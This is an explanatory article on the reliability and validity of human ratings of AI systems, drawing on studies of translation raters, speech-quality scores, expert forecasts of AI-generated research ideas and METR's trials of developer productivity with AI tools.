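# When human raters can be trusted to evaluate AI systems

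## What a human rating measures and how it can go wrong

In human evaluation, people called raters judge an AI system by scoring, comparing, labeling or approving its outputs, which may be answers to questions, translations, code or whole business documents. Developers use the ratings to choose between versions of a system, train it further, decide whether it is ready for release, and check cheaper automatic measures. Each rating stands in for a quality of the output that nobody can measure directly, and ratings are useful only to the extent that they track that quality.

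In a typical evaluation, the organisers run one or more systems on a set of tasks, remove anything from the outputs that shows which system produced them, and give the outputs to raters with written instructions. The raters record their judgements, and the organisers combine these into a result for each system, usually by averaging or majority vote. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, use the social science term "measurement instrument" for the procedures and materials that produce the result, including the guidelines, the scoring rules and the method of combining scores. Rewriting the instructions therefore creates a new instrument, even if the raters stay the same.

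### What raters record

Raters' judgements come in four common forms: scores, preferences, error labels and approvals.

A score places an output on a scale, often from 1 to 5 (a Likert scale) or from 0 to 100. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text, cites a count in which 82 of 147 studies used Likert scales. A score can cover the whole output or a single criterion. For *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building* (2026), two professors read theories without knowing whether a person or an AI system had written them. They scored each theory on clarity and coherence, causal reasoning, theoretical depth, creativity and persuasiveness, and the mean of the five scores counted as its quality. Scores are easy to average, but averaging assumes the step from 2 to 3 is as large as the step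 from 4 to 5, which the procedure doesn't guarantee. *Text Generation* (2024), a literature review, points out that a score also doesn't show which passage of a text is at fault.

A preference rating is a judgement of which output is better, or of how good an output is overall, without separate criteria. It is usually a side-by-side comparison. In *GDPval*, OpenAI's test of AI models on professional work, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) gave experts from the relevant occupation a request, its reference files and two or more unlabelled pieces of work, and asked them to rank the pieces. Each comparison took over an hour on average. When comparing, raters don't have to decide what a score of 4 means, and a strict rater can be equally strict with both outputs. But the better of two wrong answers still wins, so a win doesn't show how good an output is in absolute terms.

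Error labels show where an output is faulty. The practice is well established in machine translation. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) describes two schemes as the de facto standard at WMT, a series of shared tests for translation systems. Under Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a rater marks each faulty span of text and gives it a category and a severity, and a formula turns the marks into a score. Under Error Span Annotation (ESA), as Zouhar and Kocmi explain in *Pearmut* (2026), the rater marks spans and severities but not categories, then gives a score from 0 to 100.

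An approval is a yes or a no, so it doesn't distinguish a narrow failure from a severe one. In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026), which tested AI-generated social science research, three expert reviewers passed or failed each output on its feasibility, the credibility of its causal reasoning and the consistency of its results. Two votes out of three decided each point. Reviewers who failed an output also chose the main cause from a list of five, which recovers some of the detail that a pass or fail leaves out.

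### Why people do the judging

Human raters aren't needed for tasks whose outputs a program can check, such as writing code that must pass tests or naming the capital of France. The review *Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts these with open-ended tasks, such as drafting an essay, counselling a patient or recommending a strategy, where several different outputs may be acceptable. The classic automatic measures score an output by how closely its wording matches a reference answer, which the evaluator treats as correct, so a text with one dangerous mistake can still score well. Patwardhan and colleagues relied on experts because their tasks were hard to grade automatically, as graders often weighed structure, style, format, aesthetics and relevance as well as correctness.

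Human ratings are slow and expensive, and many researchers do without them. Zouhar and Kocmi reviewed 82 papers on translation models from 2025 and found that 55 reported no human evaluation. They worry that a developer can keep improving a system's score on an automatic measure and draw false conclusions about the system.

A language model can rate outputs in place of a person, and it costs less. Researchers have mostly decided whether to trust these model judges by comparing their ratings with people's. But Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) object in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* that the human judgements themselves might not be valid. If they aren't, a model judge that reproduces them also reproduces their errors. So the quality of human ratings matters even to an evaluator who plans to stop collecting them.

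### Target, reliability and validity

The target of an evaluation is the quality the evaluator wants to measure, such as correctness, pleasantness or benefit to the user. Reliability is how consistent the results are when someone repeats a measurement or another rater makes it. Validity is how well the measurement captures its target.

Whether a measurement is valid depends on what it is used for. Suppose a bathroom scale always reads two kilograms too high. A person who weighs 70 kilograms steps on it three times and reads 72 each time. The scale is perfectly reliable, but it gives the wrong body weight. Repeated weighing will not reveal the error, because every reading is the same, but weighing an object of known weight will. The person can still use the scale to find out whether a diet is working, because the extra two kilograms cancel out when they subtract one reading from another.

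Raters can agree consistently and still all be wrong in the same way. The review *Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* gives the example of a group of raters who all favour long answers, and so produce stable ratings even where length has nothing to do with correctness. It also notes that user satisfaction can be a valid measure of how helpful an answer seemed to its reader, but not of whether the answer was true.

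In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) had nine language models answer a ten-question survey about the hatefulness of social media comments. On the question about violence, the models agreed well with one another, but the steps of the five-point answer scale were out of order, so the threshold for a stronger answer was not always higher than the threshold for a milder one. Because the raters were models, this result is not direct evidence about people. But the survey's makers had already found that the original steps of the genocide question did not work for human raters either, and had cut its possible answers from five to two.

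### Noise and shared bias

Random errors, which change from one measurement to the next, lower reliability, while systematic errors, which push in one direction, threaten validity. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, in *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, illustrate systematic error with teams of five friends who each fire one shot from a shared rifle. One team's shots cluster around the bull's-eye. Another team's shots land consistently off target, so an onlooker would expect a sixth shot to land in the same wrong place.

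That second team has a shared bias, which is error in the same direction across raters. Averaging does not remove it. Noise is error that differs from rater to rater, and it shrinks when an evaluator averages independent ratings. It can be large even among specialists. In *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026), experts rated AI-generated research plans for a lung cancer study, some from agents with an added library of skills and some from agents without it. Ratings for the two kinds of agent differed by less than the average disagreement between experts who had read the same plan. If noise were the only problem, many more ratings could still detect a difference of that size. The paper also lists causes that more ratings would not fix, including a poor rating form and real ambiguity about what makes such a plan good.

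Part of the difference between raters is plain strictness. Sachdeva and Boudol use a model from Rasch measurement theory, a branch of the statistics of tests and questionnaires, that separates strictness from everything else in a rating:

log (p_k / p_(k−1)) = θ − δ − α − τ_k

The left side is the logarithm of the odds that a rater picks answer k rather than the next milder answer. On the right, θ is how hateful the comment is, δ is how demanding the survey question is, α is the rater's severity (how much it takes for them to call something hateful), and τ_k is the threshold between the two answers. Only θ describes the comment. Severity is a stable trait of the rater, so averaging nine ratings from one person doesn't remove it. Averaging ratings from nine people mostly cancels it if some are severe and others lenient, but any severity the whole group shares remains in the average as bias.

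A formula shows how much averaging can achieve. Suppose an output deserves a certain score, and n raters score it independently. Then

expected squared error of the average = bias² + variance / n

Here the bias is the gap between the deserved score and the average score that an unlimited number of such raters would give. The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, measures how widely individual raters' scores scatter around that average. The formula follows from splitting the error of the n raters' average score into the constant bias and the mean of their individual deviations. Squaring this sum gives the bias squared, the squared mean deviation and a cross term. The cross term is zero on average because the deviations are, and the expected square of the mean deviation is variance / n because the deviations are independent.

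Suppose raters using a scale from 0 to 100 share a bias of 8 points, and their individual errors have a standard deviation of 12. The expected squared error of one rater is then 64 + 144 = 208, and its square root, the root mean square or typical error, is 14.4 points. Averaging nine raters reduces the expected squared error to 64 + 16 = 80, for a typical error of 8.9 points.

| Raters | Bias² | Variance / n | Typical error (points) |
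|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 144 | 14.4 |
| 4 | 64 | 36 | 10.0 |
| 9 | 64 | 16 | 8.9 |
| 36 | 64 | 4 | 8.2 |
| 100 | 64 | 1.44 | 8.1 |

The typical error never falls below 8, however many raters there are. Going from one rater to nine reduces it by about 5.5 points, and going from nine to a hundred reduces it by less than one more.

A large panel can also give a misleading impression of precision. Suppose the output deserves 60, so that raters of this kind give it 68 on average. A hundred of them would typically produce an average near 68, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2.4 points on either side, and the true value of 60 would lie far outside it. The interval reflects the scatter among raters but not their bias, because the ratings alone do not reveal the true value.

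The formula also assumes that the raters' errors are independent. Raters who see one another's scores tend to converge, so their errors become correlated and the variance term shrinks more slowly than 1/n. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues, 2014) works out the general case, with biased and correlated judges, and finds that a combined judgement almost always beats that of a single member of the group. It re-analyses a sports-betting experiment in which the participants were biased and their average was not particularly accurate, but the average still did better than the individuals. Similarly, nine raters in the table are clearly better than one, but their average is still not accurate enough for anyone who needs the score to be right to within five points.

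### When the bias differs between systems

Differential bias is bias that favours one system over another, which can put the weaker system first in a ranking. Bias that affects every system equally can leave the ranking intact.

Bias can come from how the rating work is organised as well as from raters' tastes. Zouhar and Kocmi describe evaluations that assign outputs at random to whichever rater is free. A harsh rater may then see one system more often than the others, which lowers that system's average. Having every rater judge all the systems on the same tasks prevents this. It is harder to prevent raters from recognising which system produced an output. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the files in their test but did not change style or content. They acknowledge that experts may still have guessed the source, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often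 wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself as Grok. They do not show that this affected the results, but these clues could have allowed an expert to favour a preferred model.

### The question to ask of an evaluation

An evaluator can judge whether particular raters, under particular conditions, measure a given target well enough for a given decision, but not whether human raters can be trusted in general. Wallach and colleagues make the general point that an instrument valid in one context may not be valid in another, so anyone who uses it in a new context has to examine it again.

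Whether a rating can be trusted can depend on who the rater is, what they are judging, and the conditions they work under. A layperson may find a medical answer coherent and reassuring and miss a dangerous omission that a physician would catch, but may be a better judge than the physician of whether the answer was easy to follow. A rater who works carefully in the first hour may be skimming by the fourth.

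Whether ratings can be trusted depends on the decision they inform as well as on the raters. Take again the output that deserves 60 and the raters who overrate by 8 points. If the evaluator only wants to know which of two systems is better, and the raters overrate both equally, the bias does no harm. But if the evaluator will release any output that scores at least 65, this output should fail, and adding raters makes it more likely to pass. If ratings follow a normal distribution, it passes about 60% of the time with a single rater, about 77% with the average of nine, and more than 99% with the average of a hundred.

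How much error is tolerable depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Wallach and colleagues call the meaning of "sufficiently valid" one of the trickiest parts of the process. They set no fixed threshold, but say that high-stakes uses need stronger evidence. Raters with an 8-point bias may be adequate for choosing between two marketing slogans, but anyone who wants to use them to certify medical advice would first have to detect that bias.

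## Deciding what the rating stands for

How much evidence an evaluator needs about the raters depends on what their ratings stand for. The evaluator can usually decide what they stand for by asking whether every rater could sincerely agree and still be wrong.

Suppose a company plays a synthetic voice to a hundred of its customers to find out whether they like it, and all of them find it pleasant. They can't all be mistaken, because their response is what the company wants to measure. The company only has to decide whom to ask and how. Now suppose a hundred programmers read a piece of code and all call it secure. An attacker may still break into it. The programmers' judgement is a stand-in for security, so anyone who relies on it needs evidence that such programmers can tell secure code from insecure code.

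What a rating stands for can change with who the raters are or what they hear. If the company's engineers rate the voice on behalf of elderly customers, they are predicting other people's reactions, and they could all be wrong. Customers can say whether they liked a ten-second clip, but the same voice may irritate them by the third hour of an audiobook. A rating measures the target directly only when the relevant people report their own reactions to the thing the evaluator cares about.

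Rating forms often mix reactions, such as offence, with consequences, such as harm. A comment is offensive to the readers who take offence at it, and readers can legitimately differ about this, so it matters whom the evaluator asks. Harm doesn't depend on readers' reactions, and they can misjudge it in both directions. They may see harm in a crude joke that offends the whole panel but does no lasting damage, and miss it in a courteous answer that recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine. If evaluators ask whether an output is "offensive or harmful", they can't tell which one a rater meant by yes. They can avoid this by asking two separate questions, and then only the ratings of harm need checking against outside evidence.

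Other common criteria divide in the same way:

| Criterion | Reaction that people can report | Fact or consequence that needs other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | The text felt easy to follow | The reader can answer questions about it |
| Helpful | The user felt helped | The user's problem is gone |
| Convincing | The reader came away persuaded | The conclusion is true |
| Safe | The reader felt comfortable with the advice | Nobody who follows the advice gets hurt |

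### Speech quality: listeners' opinion as the target

Engineers have long used listeners' opinions to measure how good speech sounds. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations body for telecommunications, set a standard for such tests in *Methods for subjective determination of transmission quality* (1996), which is still in force. In the best-known version, as the software company Fora Soft describes it, listeners hear a short clip and rate it 5 (excellent), 4 (good), 3 (fair), 2 (poor) or 1 (bad). The average over many listeners and clips is the mean opinion score (MOS).

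Researchers now use the same score for computer-generated voices. *Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech* (Cooper, Le Maguer and colleagues, 2025) recommends that every paper on speech synthesis include a listening test or justify leaving it out, because listeners are typically the end users of speech technology. One acceptable justification is that the researchers could not find enough native listeners for a language with few resources.

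Cooper and colleagues want the people who rate a synthetic voice to resemble the people who will use it. If the voice is for language learners, then language learners should take part in the test. Native speakers could all enjoy a voice that talks too fast for a beginner, and their ratings would accurately reflect their own reactions but not how learners would react.

Many tests of synthetic speech aim to measure "naturalness", a term that Cooper and colleagues call underspecified because impressions of it depend on the context and the listener. They add that researchers often report results for naturalness after asking listeners a differently worded question. *Techniques and Challenges in Speech Synthesis* (2017) raises the concern that listeners may partly be rating how much they like the voice. Such ratings would still be useful to a company that wants a voice people like, but they would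 be weaker evidence that the voice sounds human. To find out whether people can tell the voice from a human one, the company can mix synthetic clips with recordings of people and count how often listeners identify them correctly.

Scores also depend on what else is in the test. Cooper and Yamagishi (2023), in *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, studied listeners' tendency to use the whole scale regardless of how much the clips differ in quality. They ran a series of listening tests and narrowed each one to a smaller group of better systems. If listeners spread their scores this way, the same voice might get a 4 among poor competitors but only a 3 among strong ones. Cooper and colleagues therefore reject comparisons of mean opinion scores from separate tests. A developer who wants to claim an improvement over a rival has to put both voices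 in the same test. A difference in volume or a preference for one speaker can still change the ratings, so the developer should equalise the volume and, where possible, use the same speaker.

Some qualities of a voice, such as intelligibility, can be checked against a right answer. Listeners can feel sure they understood a sentence and still have misheard it. To test intelligibility, researchers can play semantically unpredictable sentences, which are grammatical but make no sense, so that listeners can't guess a word from the words around it. The listeners write down what they hear, and the researchers compare it with the script.

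Software can now predict a mean opinion score (MOS) without any listeners. Cooper and colleagues insist on calling the result a "predicted MOS", because it is not anyone's opinion, and warn that the software may do badly on speech unlike its training data, such as speech in another language. ITU's *Mean opinion score (MOS) terminology* also separates scores that come from people from scores that come from models. When the rating stands for how pleasant speech sounds, the automatic score is only an estimate of listeners' ratings and has to match them. When it stands for how secure code is, the raters' judgment is the estimate, and a successful attack can prove it wrong even if all the raters agree.

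### Expert forecasts of research ideas

Expert reviewers often judge research proposals before anyone has carried them out. They can report directly whether an idea excites them. But when they rate how effective a proposed method will be, they are forecasting the result of an experiment.

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested such forecasts by having researchers carry out ideas that experts had rated in an earlier study. The ideas were proposals for research on language models, some written by human researchers and others generated by an AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The experts had expected the AI ideas to be more effective, giving them an average of 6.00 on a scale from 1 to 10, against 4.83 for the human ideas.

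For the new study, 43 researchers each carried out one idea, spending 103 hours on average. They chose the topics they were willing to work on, and Si and colleagues assigned each of them a random idea from those topics without revealing its source. Nineteen researchers received a human idea and 24 received an AI idea. They could adjust details such as the dataset but could not change the proposed method. Each researcher handed in the code and a short paper. Four or five expert reviewers, from a group of 58, scored each project without knowing where the idea came from.

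| Criterion (1–10) | AI ideas before | Human ideas before | AI ideas after | Human ideas after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.91 | 4.73 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 4.40 | 3.90 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.83 | 4.13 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 4.60 | 3.41 | 3.97 |

The effectiveness score of the AI ideas fell by 1.88 points, while that of the human ideas fell by 0.05. If the later scores are closer to the truth, the first reviewers overrated the AI ideas by about 1.8 points more than they overrated the human ideas. This difference is larger than the AI ideas' original lead of 1.17 points.

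The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores (p = 0.003), but the final difference between 4.13 and 4.78 was not significant (p = 0.27). Ideas vary widely in quality, so with only 43 of them, a gap of 0.65 points could easily be chance. Comparing each idea with its own earlier score removes much of that variation, which is why the difference in falls was clear even with 43 projects. Si and colleagues also ran the final comparison with each of the 181 reviews as a separate data point, and found that the human ideas scored significantly higher on effectiveness. But several reviews of one project are not independent evidence about human and AI ideas in general, so the comparison by idea is safer. The study therefore gives good evidence that the AI ideas' early lead was misleading, but only weak evidence that the human ideas were better.

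Worse execution does not seem to explain why the AI ideas lost points. Researchers spent fewer hours on them on average, 94 against 113 for the human ideas, but reviewers gave both groups of projects nearly the same scores for faithfulness to the original idea and for code quality. In six AI projects, the researchers replaced a planned study with human participants with an automatic evaluation, which may have made the work less impressive, but the gap remained when Si and colleagues left those six out.

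The reviewers' comments suggest a simpler explanation. Before the experiments, reviewers often assumed that the method would work and rated the paper that would result. One wrote that the outcome was "pretty hard to predict". After the experiments, almost all reviewers took the results into account, and they noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs that the first reviewers had mostly overlooked. On most criteria, an idea's scores before and after the experiment were only weakly correlated.

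The outcome in this study was also a human rating. Reviewers scored effectiveness after reading a paper and its code, and they could still have shared a bias, for instance towards well-written papers. The novelty score of the AI ideas also fell by about a point. An experiment doesn't make an idea less new, so part of the change must come from how people judge a finished project. But a stricter standard for finished work can't explain the whole pattern, because the novelty score of the human ideas stayed the same. The second set of reviewers could also judge effectiveness much more easily, since they could look up whether the method had beaten its competitors instead of guessing. All the ideas were about prompting language models, and a single older model generated the AI ideas, so the size of the gap may be different in other fields or with newer systems.

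### Users' reports of their own productivity

People can also misjudge an effect on their own work. The clearest evidence comes from *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a trial by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. METR recruited 16 software developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The developers listed real tasks from those projects, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. They completed 246 tasks, mostly using the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet when AI was allowed.

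Because the developers fixed the list of tasks before the coin flips, AI could not make them look more productive by splitting one task into three or by producing longer code. Becker and colleagues compared completion times and used the developers' forecasts to correct for difficulty:

log T = α + β·A + δ·log F + ε

Here T is the time a task took, A is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not, F is the forecast time without AI, and ε is the variation that the other terms don't explain. The coefficient β captures the effect of AI, and e^β − 1 is the proportional change in completion time for tasks of equal forecast difficulty. The tasks with AI happened to be somewhat harder, so a plain comparison of average times gives a slowdown of 34%, while the corrected estimate is 19%, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

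The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. After the study, having worked both with and without AI, they still estimated that it had cut their time by 20%. By that estimate, a task that takes an hour without AI would take 48 minutes with it, but based on the measured effect it would take about 71 minutes. Outside experts also wrongly predicted a reduction, with economists forecasting 39% and machine learning specialists 38%.

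The developers were fairly good at judging time in general. Their forecasts for individual tasks correlated reasonably well with the actual times (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without). They also reported their own completion times, which Becker and colleagues checked against screen recordings. On the same subset of tasks, the slowdown was 25% according to the recordings and 24% according to the developers' figures. So the developers could report how long a task had taken, but not how long it would have taken under the other condition, which they never saw. One possible reason is that AI made the work feel easier. One developer said that it "felt like less effort", and 69% of the developers kept using Cursor afterwards, but others noticed no difference in effort. If ease were the target, the developers' reports might be the best measure available, but they got the direction of AI's effect on speed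 wrong.

The result does not show that today's AI tools slow developers down. Becker and colleagues studied a few very experienced people on large projects they knew well, and warned against generalising to other settings or later models. In February, METR (2026) reported on a second experiment, which began in August 2025 and used newer tools. Ten developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more). For 47 new developers, the estimate was 4% less time (confidence interval from 15% less to 9% more).

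Both estimates suggest a speed-up, but METR regards them as very weak evidence of its size. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably discouraged others. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back some tasks to avoid doing them without AI. The experiment therefore missed many of the tasks on which developers expected AI to help most. Some developers also ran AI agents in the background while working on something else, which made it hard to tell how long a task had taken. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before.

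It is less clear how often users overestimate the benefits of AI. Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, reviewed research on AI coding assistants and found that 71% of results based on developers' perceptions were positive, compared with 55% of results based on objective measures. They call their test exploratory because many results came from the same papers. The studies also measured different things, so the gap doesn't show that any particular developer was mistaken.

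An objective measure can also measure the wrong thing. *Equal Access, Unequal Gains?* (2026) studied NAV IT, a Norwegian public-sector organisation, where developers felt more productive with AI although measures of activity in their code repositories, including commits (saved changes to the code) and lines added, didn't rise significantly. A developer who solves a harder problem in fewer lines would look less productive on such measures, so the NAV IT developers may have been right.

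Even if workers report their speed accurately, an employer may not learn what it wants to know. In a survey of 349 technical workers published in May, METR (2026) asked separately about speed and about the value of the work. The median reported gain was threefold for speed but only 1.4 to 2 times for value, depending on the wording of the question. For example, a researcher might use AI to build a dashboard in an afternoon instead of weeks, even though the project hardly needed it. Even the figures for value may be too high. METR examined seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could inspect public work for two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

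METR knows of only one study that collected both survey answers and experimental results for the same people on the same measure, the trial by Becker and colleagues. Nobody can therefore correct other people's estimates by subtracting the 40-point error in that trial.

### Checking forecasts against outcomes

When a rating stands for a future result, the evaluator has to check it against actual results before relying on it, though not for every output. Suppose a company has AI systems write sales emails and asks its marketing staff which emails will get the most replies. It can record the staff's ratings, send a random sample of the emails to comparable groups of customers, and count the replies. The sample has to include emails the staff rated poorly, because otherwise the company won't learn how those would have done, just as METR couldn't measure AI's effect on tasks that developers held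 back. The company should also compare forecasts with replies separately for each AI system, because its staff may overrate one system's style. If people have to judge the outcome, they shouldn't know the earlier ratings or which system wrote the email.

In health advice and tutoring, the outcomes that matter may take months to appear, and measuring them may require a trial. Until someone has measured them, a high rating shows that people expect the advice or the lesson to work.

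## Choosing raters who are able to judge

When a rating stands in for a fact or an outcome, raters have to be able to notice errors. They need access to the relevant evidence, enough time to examine it and the knowledge to understand it. Raters who judge by impression also need to have learned which of their earlier judgements were wrong.

A rater may have to decide whether a chatbot has summarised a tenancy agreement accurately. According to the summary, the tenant can leave at one month's notice. Without the agreement, the rater can only judge whether this sounds plausible. A rater who has the agreement but only a minute to read it may miss an exception on page 14, or may find it and not realise that its legal wording doubles the notice period. A housing lawyer who has seen tenants lose such disputes would look for the exception straight away.

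Some of these conditions can make up for others. A layperson with an hour and a reliable legal guide might catch an error that the lawyer catches in a minute. But neither can catch it without seeing the agreement.

### When experience produces skill

Daniel Kahneman was known for experiments on flawed judgement and Gary Klein for field studies of skilled firefighters, so they expected to disagree about experts. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they found that they mostly agreed. In their view, intuition becomes skilled under two conditions. The environment must contain cues that reliably go with particular outcomes, and people must have long practice with quick, clear feedback on their judgements. Nurses in intensive care for newborns meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, although at first they couldn't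 explain how. Stock traders don't meet the first, because any public information that predicted a share's price would already have changed the price.

People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century physician who had hunches about which patients would develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients. This infected them, and their illness then seemed to confirm his hunches.

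People can't reliably tell whether their own intuition is skilled. As an army psychologist, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could predict how they would do. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, yet he felt just as sure about the next candidate. Confidence often depends on how well the available information fits together, and a fluent but false answer can fit together very well. Evaluators therefore shouldn't choose raters by how confident they are.

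Shanteau (1992) argued in *Competence in experts* that an expert's competence depends on the task as well as the person. According to Kahneman and Klein's summary of his review, he found real expertise among livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, accountants and grain inspectors, but poor performance among stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges and personnel selectors. Experts tended to do well where outcomes were predictable, feedback was good and what they judged did not change. Like a grain sample, a chatbot's answer does not change, but its effect on a person who follows it is much harder to predict.

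Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both of Shanteau's lists because they were skilled at some parts of their work and not at others. Auditors, for example, may be good at checking unpaid invoices and much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and think it is typical of professionals.

Someone who rates chatbot answers for a living may judge thousands a year and still not become skilled. They may mark a medical answer as accurate and never learn that it gave the wrong dose. If their employer scores them on how often they agree with other raters, that feedback teaches them to predict their colleagues, so when all the raters trust confident prose, each gets a good score for doing so.

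Raters in this position are likely to judge whether an answer reads well instead of whether it is correct. Kahneman and Klein call this replacement of a hard question with an easier one attribute substitution. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (Saphra, Cho and colleagues, 2023) draws a similar lesson from the history of machine translation and text generation: without clear guidance, raters put fluency ahead of qualities such as factual accuracy.

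Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuition, though, and raters don't have to rely on it. Someone who runs the code or opens the cited study can find an error without years of feedback. An evaluator who can't find raters with that experience can therefore give less experienced people the sources and pay them for the time it takes to check.

### Professional translators and crowd workers

Machine translation offers some of the clearest comparisons between kinds of rater, because researchers have had different groups judge the same texts. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had professional raters re-rate twenty sets of translations from the 2020 WMT translation tests, ten from English into German and ten from Chinese into English. Human translators had produced three of the German sets and two of the English ones, and the raters didn't know which.

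Six professional translators for each language pair marked the errors. A major error usually cost five points and a minor one a single point, and three translators rated each passage. Six other professionals per language pair rated the same translations on a scale from 0 to 6, and so did crowd workers, who are people hired online for small tasks. The Chinese to English results show how much the choice of rater mattered:

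| Raters and method | Human translation A | Human translation B | Best-placed machine translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMT's crowd workers, 0–100 scale | not rated | 9th of 9 | 1st |
| Crowd workers, 0–6 scale | 2nd of 10 | 7th of 10 | 1st |
| Professionals, 0–6 scale | 1st of 10 | 2nd of 10 | 3rd |
| Professionals marking errors | 1st of 10 | 2nd of 10 | 3rd |

The two middle rows are the fairest comparison, because both groups used the same scale. The crowd workers barely distinguished between the translations, with averages from 4.83 to 5.11, while the professionals' averages ran from 3.89 to 4.34. The professionals gave three ratings per passage instead of one, but that probably explains little of the difference, since each crowd average already combined about 2,000 ratings.

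WMT's own crowd workers also lacked evidence, because they compared each translation with another English translation instead of the Chinese original. They could mark down a correct translation for differing from the other one. Raters who see one sentence at a time lack context too, and *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) argues that they can't detect errors that only show up across sentences. A system might call the same official a "minister" in one sentence and a "priest" in the next, and each sentence could look fine alone.

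One of the German translations suggests that the crowd workers and WMT's raters shared a bias. Linguists had made this translation by paraphrasing an existing one as heavily as they could. Both groups of professionals ranked it third, ahead of every machine translation, while the crowd workers ranked it fifth and WMT's raters ranked it last of ten. Freitag and colleagues conclude that crowd workers prefer literal translations, which are easier to rate. But WMT's raters for German also ranked the paraphrase low, even though they were researchers and translators.

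The best evidence that the professionals are right, since there is no answer key to check them against, is that two separate groups using different methods ranked the systems in nearly the same order. The groups agreed much less about individual passages, where the correlation between their scores was about 0.5 (1 would mean that both groups put the passages in the same order). The professionals also differed in strictness, with their average error points for Chinese to English ranging from 3.50 to 6.27. Professional ratings of this kind are good evidence about which system is better over many passages, but weaker evidence about any one translation.

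Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison with newer systems in *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*. They took English-to-Russian translations from WMT's 2024 round, seven sets by machines and one by a human, and recruited 13 professional translators through tests and interviews. A second group, of in-house raters, were native Russian speakers with advanced English who weren't required to have a degree or experience in translation.

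| | WMT's raters | In-house raters | Professional translators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time per passage | 34 seconds | 2.5 minutes | 6.3 minutes |
| Errors marked per passage | 0.65 | 3.34 | 4.66 |
| Share of the professionals' errors that they also marked | 21% | 52% | – |
| Groups of systems they could tell apart by overall score | 2 | 6 | 7 |

The passages average about 35 words. Reading the original and the translation once takes perhaps 20 seconds, so WMT's typical rater had about 15 seconds left to compare them, mark the errors and choose a score.

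Marking more errors isn't necessarily better, because some of the marked errors could be false alarms. Popov and colleagues concede that they have no objective measure of how good the ratings are. But the professionals also marked 90% of the errors WMT's raters had marked, so WMT's raters seem mostly to have missed errors rather than looked for different ones. The professionals disagreed more with the in-house raters. About a third of the errors the in-house raters marked were not errors according to the professionals.

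The study can't separate the effect of the raters' skill from that of the time they spent. The in-house raters followed nearly the same procedure as WMT's, so the difference between those two groups probably comes from the people, the time they took, or both. The professionals also used a more detailed rating form and earned twice the in-house raters' hourly wage, and Popov and colleagues couldn't afford to have the same people try every method. Working slowly may have improved the ratings, or more skilled raters may have chosen to take longer. Extra ratings did not close the gap. When three in-house raters judged every passage instead of one, their averages still separated the systems into only six groups.

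These professional translators didn't always favour human work. They gave the best machine a higher score than the human translation for accuracy (83.65 against 80.81 out of 100), but a lower one for fluency (84.08 against 87.08).

### Recognising AI-written text

People also vary widely in their ability to recognise AI-written text, a task where researchers do know the right answer. *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (2021) tested whether people without special training could tell if a story, news article or recipe was written by a human or a machine. With texts by the language model GPT-3, they did no better than chance. The researchers then tried three quick kinds of training: detailed instructions, annotated examples and pairs of texts to compare. Accuracy rose to 55% at most, and the improvement was not significant across the three kinds of text.

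Four years later, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) reported a very different result in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors*. Raters labelled 300 non-fiction articles as human or AI-written and explained each decision in a paragraph. The AI articles came from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-pro, all much stronger than GPT-3. The majority vote of five raters who often used language models for writing was wrong about only one article. These raters beat most of the automatic detectors in the study, even when the researchers had paraphrased or "humanised" the AI text to disguise it.

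These five people had no special training or feedback on the task, which seems to contradict Kahneman and Klein. But people who often write with a language model read a lot of text that they know is AI-written, because they requested it, and they also know plenty of human writing. They may have learned the difference from these many examples whose source they knew. The cues were also regular. The raters relied heavily on particular words, as well as on subtler features that are hard for automatic detectors to assess.

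The two studies don't show how much experience alone contributes, because the texts and models also differed, and having to write a paragraph about each article probably made Russell and colleagues' raters read more carefully. A majority vote also hides individual mistakes. If five people are each right 93% of the time and err independently, their majority will be wrong about roughly one article in 300. An evaluator who hires only one such person should expect more errors, and should retest that person when new models write differently.

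A rater who is good at recognising AI text isn't necessarily good at judging whether the text is true. The skill can even cause a problem, because a rater who recognises the source is no longer rating blind.

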